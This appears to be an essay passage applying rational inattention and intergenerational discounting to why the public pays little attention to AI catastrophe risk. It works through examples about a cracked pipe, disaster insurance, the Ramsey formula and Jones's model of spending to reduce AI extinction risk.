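Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose Ruth asks a plumber whether the pipe under her house is cracked. If she thinks the chances are even, a reliable answer removes a lot of uncertainty. If she is already 99 percent sure the pipe is sound, the same answer removes very little, because she will almost certainly hear what she expects.

Economists usually measure uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no question where the chance of "yes" is *p*, entropy is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), measured in nats. Even odds give 0.69 nats, a 10 percent chance gives 0.33 and a 1 percent chance gives 0.06. The information Ruth gets is her entropy before she looks minus her average entropy afterwards. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain that this amount is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions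 she would need to ask if she chose them well.

A rationally inattentive person maximises

expected payoff − λ × information

where λ is the price of attention, which *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information. It includes the effort of reading and thinking, so it is higher for someone who is tired or finds the subject confusing.

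Sims's 2003 version had a fixed limit on information, so Ruth could study a war only by studying AI less, as in the finite pool of attention. If each unit of information instead takes the same amount of effort, she can study both when both are worth it.

### Whether to look

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Ruth's pipe is cracked. If it is, it will burst this winter and cost her $5,000. Replacing it now costs $1,000 and prevents the damage. If she learns nothing more, she should leave it alone, because her expected loss is $500, half the cost of replacing it. If she could find out for certain, she would replace the pipe only if it were cracked, at an expected cost of $100. So finding out is worth $400 to her.

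Certainty also takes 0.33 nats, so it is worth up to about 1.2 per nat to her. But she can settle for less than certainty, for example by spending a minute listening for drips. That could be worth doing even at a higher cost per nat, because she only needs a sign that raises her estimate above 20 percent, the point at which replacing the pipe becomes worthwhile.

Matějka and McKay's solution leads to a test of whether even the briefest look is worthwhile. It isn't if

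0.1 × e^(4/λ) + 0.9 × e^(−1/λ) ≤ 1

The 4 is Ruth's gain from replacing a cracked pipe, since she spends 1 to avoid losing 5, and the −1 is her loss from replacing a sound one. If *x* = e^(1/λ), the borderline case is *x*⁵ − 10*x* + 9 = 0. The solution above 1 is *x* ≈ 1.352, so λ is about 3.3. If λ is higher than that, Ruth should neither look at the pipe nor replace it.

At lower prices she should look, but not thoroughly enough to avoid every mistake.

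| Price of attention (λ, per nat) | Chance she replaces a cracked pipe | Chance she replaces a sound pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% |
| 2 | 49% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% | 2% |
| Above 3.3 | 0% | 0% |

If a thousand people were in Ruth's position and attention cost each of them 4 per nat, about a hundred pipes would burst, and none of the owners would have made a mistake.

### When one person can do little

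Now suppose Ruth shares the pipe with nine neighbours and can replace only her own section, which would prevent a tenth of her damage. Replacing it costs 1 and saves her 0.5 if the pipe is cracked and nothing if it is sound. It is the worse choice either way, and Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive person never picks an option that is worse in every case. Nothing Ruth could learn about the pipe would change what she does, so she gains nothing by investigating it.

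Downs (1957) had already made a similar argument about voters in *Economic Theory of Political Action*. Learning about politics takes time, and a better-informed vote changes nothing unless it decides the election, which almost never happens in a large electorate. Even a little time spent learning therefore outweighs the expected benefit, however much the voter would lose if the wrong party won. Downs concluded that most people's ignorance of politics is sensible. Economists call this rational ignorance.

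Downs allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or lobby the government. Everyone also picks up some "free" information without trying, from conversations, a newspaper at the barber's, or the car radio.

The argument is weaker if people care about strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that a letter from Ruth has a one in a billion chance of preventing human extinction. If she values her own life at $10 million and counts nobody else's, the letter is worth one cent to her. But there are about eight billion people, so the letter would save eight lives on average, which would justify many evenings of reading and writing. If the chance is instead one in a quadrillion, it would save 0.000008 lives on average and she might reasonably not write it, but nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

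### Why people go without disaster insurance

Many people don't insure against rare disasters even when the price is good. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, a draft of the paper later published as *Neglecting Disaster* (2004), tried to explain this without assuming that people are irrational. In their model, a homeowner doesn't know how likely a disaster is or what insurance costs, and has to spend time or money to find out. She can buy a policy without checking, investigate first, or ignore the risk. If the disaster is rare enough, even an enormous loss has a small expected value, and the expected gain from investigating isn't worth the time or money.

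If this is right, combining dangers should draw more attention to them. Suppose Ruth's price of attention is 2 per nat and each of ten separate hazards has a 1 percent chance of costing her 5. A 1 percent hazard is worth her attention only if the price is below about 0.96, so she ignores all ten. If a single measure costing 1 protected her against all of them, the combined chance would be nearly 10 percent and the measure would be worth considering. Kunreuther and Pauly describe something like this in American home insurance. In the 1930s, few people bought an extension to their fire policies that covered perils such as tornadoes and hail. Demand rose after a hurricane hit New England in 1938, many banks began to require the extension for mortgages, and it later became part of the standard policy. A law requiring independent tests of AI models might likewise get attention as protection against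 scams, cyberattacks and loss of control together, even if none of the three would get attention alone.

But Kunreuther and Pauly doubted that the cost of information was the full explanation. In one experiment they describe, people were told how likely a fictitious chemical plant was to kill someone living nearby, but they couldn't make use of the figure. They judged the plant about equally safe whether the chance was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997), a US National Science Foundation account of Kunreuther's earlier research, reports that people fail to insure mainly because they believe disasters won't happen to them, and that the cost of insurance and the perceived odds matter little.

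### What the model predicts for AI

People should pay more attention to AI when they have more at stake, when they have more control over the outcome, and when information becomes easier to get. Stakes here are what a person's own choice can change, so a danger could kill everyone and still give someone almost no reason to study it if their choices would make little difference.

This fits some of what people do. Ruth can speak at a county meeting about a data centre, where she may be one of forty people in the room, and she can take a chatbot away from a child. She has far less influence over whether a company in California loses control of its models. People have organised against data centres, and messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction. The free information that Downs described could also explain how most Americans came to worry about AI while online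 searches for "AI extinction" stayed low for years. They may have heard about the danger on the way to work and had no reason to look further.

The model does less well at explaining why AI ranks below inflation. Ruth's vote has no more effect on prices than on AI, so she should be equally ignorant about both. She may still know more about prices, because she sees them while shopping and uses them to plan her spending. But Gallup asks which problem is most important, and someone can know a lot about grocery prices without thinking they matter more than human survival.

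Learning about AI now takes much less effort, since a chatbot will summarise the arguments in two minutes, but there is little sign that this has made AI more of a priority. Rational inattention can explain this if people think they have no control over what happens, because information that can't change a decision is useless even when it is easy to get. A bias that keeps people from thinking about the danger at all would produce the same result.

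Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, argues that people who sensibly ignore an unlikely event become more uncertain when it happens, and disagree more about what comes next, because they had not thought it through beforehand. If so, the AI break-ins of 2026 may have left the public more uncertain about AI than before. Pollsters could check whether people's estimates of the danger became more spread out after July, as well as whether the average rose.

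### How to tell it from bias

Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, distinguish two reasons why people don't act on available information. Frictions are obstacles to using the information, such as the effort of paying attention. Mental gaps are mistaken beliefs, or a failure to think of something that matters. They found that most studies don't test which is responsible, and that highly cited papers tend to assume one explanation and rule out the rest. People should respond to change differently depending on which is responsible.

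| What changes | If attention is low because it isn't worth the cost | If attention is low because of a bias |
|---|---|---|
| People get a real say in the outcome | They read more | They read about as much as before |
| A warning becomes more vivid but contains no new facts | Little happens | They pay more attention |
| Good information becomes free and easy to use | They respond as much as the facts warrant | They ignore it or overreact |
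| The news gets worse, and they could do something about it | They look more closely | They may look away |

The best evidence on free information comes from floods. In *Information versus attention in flood risk disclosure*, Albarracín and Hyde (2026) had about 1,500 people make hypothetical choices between real homes on the Gulf Coast. Without any disclosure, the cost of flood insurance barely affected their choices, as both accounts would predict. When they saw precise estimates of the premiums, they were willing to pay $3.34 a year in extra housing costs to avoid each dollar of annual premium. People reacted four to six times more strongly than Albarracín and Hyde calculated a rational person would, given what each disclosure revealed. The information itself explained at most 30 percent of the response. The rest seems to have come from the disclosures making people think about floods,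 which suggests a mental gap, though people might choose differently when spending real money.

Maćkowiak and colleagues cite research in which investors logged into their accounts less often after the market fell. If usefulness alone determined how much attention people paid, it is hard to see why investors would check less just when they had lost money. People who find AI catastrophe frightening might avoid the subject in the same way, and such avoidance wouldn't be rational inattention.

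Researchers could test whether people pay little attention to AI risk because they have little control over it. They could invite people to recommend whether their state should require safety tests for AI models, and promise to pass the result to a legislator. Half would join a panel of twelve, and half would be among ten thousand people voting online. Everyone would get the same short articles about losing control of AI, and the researchers would record how long they spent reading. If people on the small panel read for much longer, lack of control would explain much of the inattention. If both groups skimmed, a bias would be a more likely explanation, though some people might not have believed the promise.

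### What the model takes for granted

Critics often complain that rational inattention can fit almost any behavior. If Ruth ignores the pipe, an economist can say that λ, the burden of attention, is 4 per nat for her. Or λ may be 2 and she thinks a crack is very unlikely, or λ may be almost zero and she doubts that replacing the pipe would help. Because nobody can observe λ, the theory can always explain one person's neglect.

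Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the model makes testable predictions, and that enough detailed data on choices would reveal the cost of attention. In laboratory experiments they describe, people looked at a hundred red and blue balls on a screen and won money for judging correctly how many were blue. They took more care when more money was at stake, as the model predicts. But they found it much harder to tell 49 blue balls from 51 than 10 from 90. The entropy formula implies that these tasks are equally hard, since each is a choice between two answers. The results support the general idea but not the exact formula, so the cut-off of 3.3 is better read as an illustration than a measurement. Polls about AI provide nothing like the data such a test needs.

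The model also assumes that people have a view of the stakes before they decide whether to look. Ruth used her 10 percent estimate to work out whether the pipe was worth investigating, but she doesn't know what condition the pipe is in. Suppose attention costs 2 per nat and the right estimate, given everything a plumber could tell her about houses like hers, is 10 percent. She looks if she starts from that estimate, but if she wrongly starts from 1 percent, looking isn't worth it and she never finds out that she was wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that wrong starting beliefs can do more damage in this model than in ordinary ones, because they also misdirect attention.

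The most serious problem with calling inattention to AI rational is that inattention can preserve the belief that justifies it, even when that belief has little basis. Carl thinks an AI takeover is science fiction, so he doesn't read about it and goes on thinking so. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but he may have got his original belief from a film.

Maćkowiak and colleagues think the model best describes repeated decisions, because people can learn over time what is worth noticing. They expect it to fit new, quick, one-time decisions less well. A manager who has read hundreds of job applications knows which lines to check, but a driver whose tyre bursts has no such practice. Deciding how much to worry about losing control of AI is also new, although people have years rather than seconds to do it.

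### Sensible for each, ruinous for all

Without an agreement, Ruth and her nine neighbours each had good reason to ignore their shared pipe, and none would pay anything to learn about it. But suppose they could agree to replace all ten sections or none. Replacing them all would cost 10 and save 50 if the pipe were cracked, which is ten times the figures for Ruth's private pipe. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as cutting the price of attention to a tenth. The ten of them together should therefore be willing to pay up to 33 per nat to learn about the pipe, and only one person would have to do the learning.

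Downs saw the same conflict in politics. Most people would benefit if everybody were well informed, because the government would have to serve them better, but each of them gets that benefit whether or not they inform themselves. He called becoming informed "collectively rational, but individually irrational." Governments usually solve problems like this by compulsion, such as by taxing everyone to pay for an army. Downs thought governments couldn't compel people to be well informed, partly because nobody could agree on what people ought to know.

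Governments can tax people to pay a few specialists to examine a risk, and this may be the better comparison for AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards. Most of them haven't read about how anyone would test a model, but they don't need to. People can want bridges inspected without understanding bridges, because supporting an inspection takes much less attention than doing one.

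But the specialists and the companies they inspect have incentives of their own. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2014) analyses how people with limited attention plan for both normal times and a rare disaster. They divide their attention so that the expected loss from acting badly, multiplied by the probability of having to act, is the same in both cases. If the disaster is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the expected loss when they have to use their plan for it is a thousand times larger. The paper's example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power. The staff had to vent a reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. The published version, *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (2018), describes people in this position as "consciously unprepared".

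Limited liability makes this worse, because a firm's owners can't lose more than the firm is worth, so they have less reason to plan for a disaster that would bankrupt it. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt found that, under reasonable assumptions, a planner who cared about everybody's welfare would make such firms think more about rare events, even if they performed somewhat worse in normal times. An AI company that caused a catastrophe could lose everything it owned and still pay for almost none of the damage. The same company has good reason to read a bill on safety testing line by line, while Ruth has almost none. Downs expected governments to give extra weight to the people who try to influence them.

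## Caring less about distant harm: bias or reasonable discounting

People who are well informed about a danger can still care less about it because it is years away. Climate psychologists mostly saw this as a mistake, but governments do it deliberately when they assess whether a sea wall is worth building. Economists call it discounting, which means giving less weight to a harm because it is later or less certain.

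### Four reasons to care less

Suppose Carl can fit a new house with cheap pipes that will fail in 80 years and flood whoever lives there. He might care little about the flood because the house may have burned down by then. He might expect the owners in 2106 to be much richer than he is, or to have better pumps, so that a flood will hurt them less. He might not care because he will be dead. Or he might think that a flood in 2106 matters less than the same flood tomorrow just because it happens later.

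Almost everyone accepts that a harm that may never happen deserves less weight. Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, objected to treating this as a reason to discount for time itself. Forecasts about 2106 are more likely to be wrong than forecasts about next year, but a flood in 2106 would be just as bad if it happened. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a yearly discount against Parfit's objections, as a way to account for events that an economic model leaves out. Its rates tend to be lower than those people seem to use in practice.

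Economists and philosophers also widely accept that a loss matters less to richer people, but only when wealth makes the loss easier to bear. A rich homeowner will hardly notice a $5,000 repair after a flood, but money can't bring back someone who drowned in it.

Carl's death is a good reason for him to ignore harm to himself in 2106, but somebody else will be living in the house. For a whole society, the equivalent is the chance that nobody will be left. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, discounted for this at 0.1 percent a year, according to Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*

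The idea that later simply counts for less is called pure time preference, and most of the philosophical argument is about this.

### The Ramsey formula

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, worked out how much a nation should save for the future. Economists still use a formula from that work:

r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a future benefit loses value for each year people have to wait for it. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the part of *r* that comes from the delay alone. If δ is zero, a happy year in 2106 counts as much as a happy year now. The growth rate, *g*, is how fast consumption per person rises each year, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for somebody who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The product ηg is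 therefore the part of *r* that reflects Carl's point about wealth.

If δ is 1 percent, η is 1 and *g* is 2 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent. A harm 10 years away then gets 74 percent (1/1.03^10) of the weight of the same harm today, and one 80 years away gets 9 percent.

Stern used a discount rate of about 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, used a long-term rate of 4.5 percent, with pure time preference (δ) at 1.5 percent. The gap between their discount rates led them to very different views of how fast to cut emissions.

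Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked more than 200 experts what discount rate governments should use for projects lasting over a century. The median answer was 2 percent, and more than three quarters found that rate acceptable, although individual recommendations ran from 0 to 10 percent. For δ, the rate for discounting future welfare solely because it comes later, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent.

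Most of the experts didn't simply apply the formula, since the rates they recommended often differed from what their own figures for δ, η and *g* implied. One reason to depart from it is uncertainty about whether later generations will be richer. A careful society saves more in case they aren't, which lowers the discount rate. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduces it by about one percentage point on a global average.

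In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) report that philosophers who specialise in discounting also favoured a 2 percent discount rate as a group, though for different ethical reasons than economists. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

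### Whether later counts for less

Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments just because they come later, and he blamed the habit on weak imagination. Weber would say something similar about flooding in 50 years. Ramsey seems to have been less strict in private, remarking in an earlier talk to friends that the eventual death of everything was so far off that its present value at compound discount was almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. The distinction is useful because Ruth can be impatient about her own pleasures without wanting Congress to be impatient on behalf of people who aren't born yet.

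Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. He made an exception for uncertainty, since it is harder to know how our actions will affect later people, or even whether they will exist.

In a 1992 essay arguing against discounting future harm, Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 10^25 deaths today, far more people than have ever lived. Even at 1 percent, it would outweigh more than 400 million. Parfit also compared time with space. Faraway people are often harder to help and less closely tied to us, but nobody proposes discounting a harm for each mile of distance. He thought we should account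 for such differences directly, in both space and time.

One reply is that if citizens care less about the distant future, perhaps a democratic government should too. Economists who base the discount rate on market returns rely partly on this argument. Parfit answered that a vote can settle what a government may do, but not whether the voters are right to care less. Most people who will be alive in 2106 also can't vote now. The democratic argument gives little support to inaction on AI, because most of the people who would die in a catastrophe in the next decade or two are alive now, and large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules.

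A stronger reply is that people are entitled to care more about their own families. Mogensen points out that caring more about one's wife than about strangers doesn't imply that strangers matter less. The next generation are our children and the one after are our grandchildren, so our special concern can reasonably fade with each generation as the family tie weakens.

Special concern for people close to us comes on top of what we owe to anybody. Once it has faded completely, a remote descendant should still count as much as a stranger alive today, which rules out discounting at a constant rate forever. At 1.5 percent a year, the welfare of people 500 years from now would count for so little that, to be consistent, we would have to value one of us above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen, who defends discounting based on special concern, thinks that would be excessive clan loyalty.

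### What discounting can excuse

The table shows how much weight a harm keeps at various rates. The middle column is for 2050, the median expert's date for AGI.

| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 2050 | Harm in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | 87% | 72% | 33% |
| 2% (median expert) | 82% | 62% | 21% |
| 3% | 74% | 49% | 9% |
| 4.5% (Nordhaus) | 64% | 35% | 3% |

Someone who thinks of climate change as a disaster of the 2100s can therefore defend much of her unconcern. At 3 percent a year, discounting removes more than nine tenths of the harm before she considers how likely it is. The defence is weaker at Stern's lower rate, and it doesn't cover the floods and heatwaves that are already happening.

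Discounting does very little to justify being unconcerned about AI catastrophe if one accepts a short timeline. At 3 percent a year, a catastrophe ten years away keeps about three quarters of its weight. Even at 10 percent, the highest rate anyone recommended in Drupp and colleagues' survey, it would keep 39 percent. Reducing its weight to 1 percent by discounting alone would take a rate of about 58 percent a year, which would also make saving for retirement hardly worthwhile.

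Even these figures are too favorable to Carl, because part of the 3 percent comes from people getting richer, which doesn't make their deaths matter less. Without that part, the rate in the earlier example falls to 1 percent. Deaths ten years away then keep 91 percent of their weight, and deaths 80 years away keep 45 percent.

The chance of extinction is a reason to discount other harms. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will be around to suffer from climate change in 2100. That might justify Ruth in worrying a little less about sea levels, but it gives her no reason to worry less about AI.

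Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models people who care only about themselves and discount later years by 1 percent a year. They divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent, it comes at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of national income on reducing the risk in each of the ten years.

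If the danger is 20 years away, the figure falls to 10.2 percent a year. Jones attributes the drop mostly to the extra years available for spending, so it doesn't imply that people should care much less about a later catastrophe. Giving modest weight to a future generation raises the main figure from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

The best amount can also be zero. As a rough rule, Jones finds that spending is worthwhile only if

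(share of the removable risk that one year's national income would eliminate) × (years available) × (value of the removable risk, in years of income)

is more than 1. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it is 0.3, and people should spend nothing. The same happens if spending hardly reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, and a third of them gave zero.

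Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so 15.8 percent is an illustration, not a recommended budget. Under the model, Carl can justify paying little if he thinks that the danger is very unlikely, which is a respectable view given the disagreement among experts, or that nothing he could pay for would reduce it. The danger being ten or twenty years away gives him only a weak reason.

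### Family, country and everyone alive

People also give less weight to harm that falls on strangers. Few people would blame a woman for spending thousands of dollars on her mother's care rather than giving the same sum to a hospital in Bangladesh.

Sidgwick thought everyone's happiness counted equally, but he didn't blame people for caring more about those close to them. He reasoned that affection is one of the main sources of happiness, that people know best what their own families need, and that most people can't do much good for more than a few others. If people suppressed these attachments, he thought, they would have only a feeble goodwill towards everybody.

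This gives Americans some defence for caring less about warming, since much of the harm will fall on poor countries. But to most Americans, a Bangladeshi born in 2080 is no more a stranger than one living now, so Mogensen concludes that family ties give no reason to prefer helping the living one. Emissions also inflict harm rather than withhold aid, and Parfit thought special relationships made no difference to the wrong of inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds Parfit's view hard to believe, because most of us would think it worse to steer a runaway trolley onto our own child than onto a stranger.

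If AI killed everyone, the defence would fail for a simpler reason. Ruth's mother would die along with the strangers. Even if Ruth cared about only five people, all five would die, so making extinction less likely would help them as much as it would help anybody in Bangladesh, and she wouldn't have to choose between them.

Mogensen makes a related point about decisions the whole world makes together, and gives risks from AI as an example. Suppose two mothers' children are drowning next to a third child, a stranger to both. The mothers can save exactly two children, but only by working together. It seems obvious that they should save their own two, even though neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, everyone now alive may together have special reason to protect the next generation, who are all somebody's children. Such partiality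 is a reason to worry more about a catastrophe expected soon.

Discounting for distance can still excuse a lack of concern about a more limited disaster. If AI caused mass death in a single distant country, an American could have the same reasons for caring less about it as for caring less about a flood there.

### How to recognise a bias

Low concern about AI can be reasonable if it comes from a low estimate of the probability. To call it a bias, we need signs that the person isn't weighing probabilities and dates at all. There are three useful signs.

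The best-studied bias in how people discount the future is a preference that reverses as time passes. Many people would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. A person who discounts at a constant rate never does this, since an extra day's delay reduces the value by the same proportion whenever it comes. The reversals fit hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward or harm falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A common formula for the weight is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *t* is the delay and *k* sets how steeply the weight falls.

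Suppose Ruth's discount parameter, *k*, is 0.5 a year, and a law on AI safety would cost her 4 now and spare her a harm of 10 four years later. If the law starts now, the harm counts for 10/3, or 3.3, which is less than 4, so she opposes the law. If it starts in ten years, the cost counts for 4/6, or 0.67, and the harm for 10/8, or 1.25, so she supports it. When the ten years are up, she will oppose it again, and she could go on preferring a later start for the rest of her life.

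The test suits individuals better than parliaments. The philosopher John Broome thinks it incoherent for policymakers to adopt plans they can foresee abandoning. Mogensen replies that a society's members change, and later members can reasonably have other loyalties. That reply doesn't apply to Ruth, because she is one person. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they support rules on AI, but I know of none who have varied the start date for the same people, so the data for this test don't seem to exist. Researchers would also need to ask about the cost, since someone may prefer a later start to have time to prepare.

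Another sign of bias is concern that stays the same when the evidence changes. But a reasonable change can be too small for a poll to detect. Suppose Carl puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and thinks break-ins like those of 2026 are three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. After the break-ins, he should raise his estimate to about 3 percent, and he could still honestly tell a pollster that he isn't concerned.

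The available evidence is ambiguous. Conservatives' concern about AI ending humanity hardly changed between 2023 and September 2026, despite the break-ins. That looks like insensitivity, but it could be a sensible response from people who distrust the messengers, and the rise in concern among liberals could be an overreaction. Menon and Zhang's experiment with nearer dates is no clearer a test, because people may not have believed the dates. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to see a risk estimate of 1 percent or 10 percent from the same source, and check whether the 10 percent group worried more.

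People can also give conflicting answers to closely related questions. The clearest data on AI come from researchers rather than the public. Jones notes that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5 percent on one question and 10 percent on a narrower one, which asked only about catastrophe caused by humans losing control of AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the researchers as a group were inconsistent. This doesn't show that they worried too little, since the 10 percent could be the mistake.

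Pollsters could try something similar on the public, describing the same danger to some people as a 10 percent risk over ten years and to others as a 1.05 percent risk in each of those years. If the first group were much more worried, people's worry would depend partly on the wording, when it should depend on the probability.

Jones also makes a rougher comparison with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income in response to the pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. Jones warns against relying on the analogy, because the pandemic was short and nobody is sure that 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison also reveals an inconsistency only in people who accept the experts' figure. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand can stay indoors for a year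 to avoid a virus and spend nothing on AI risk without contradicting themselves.
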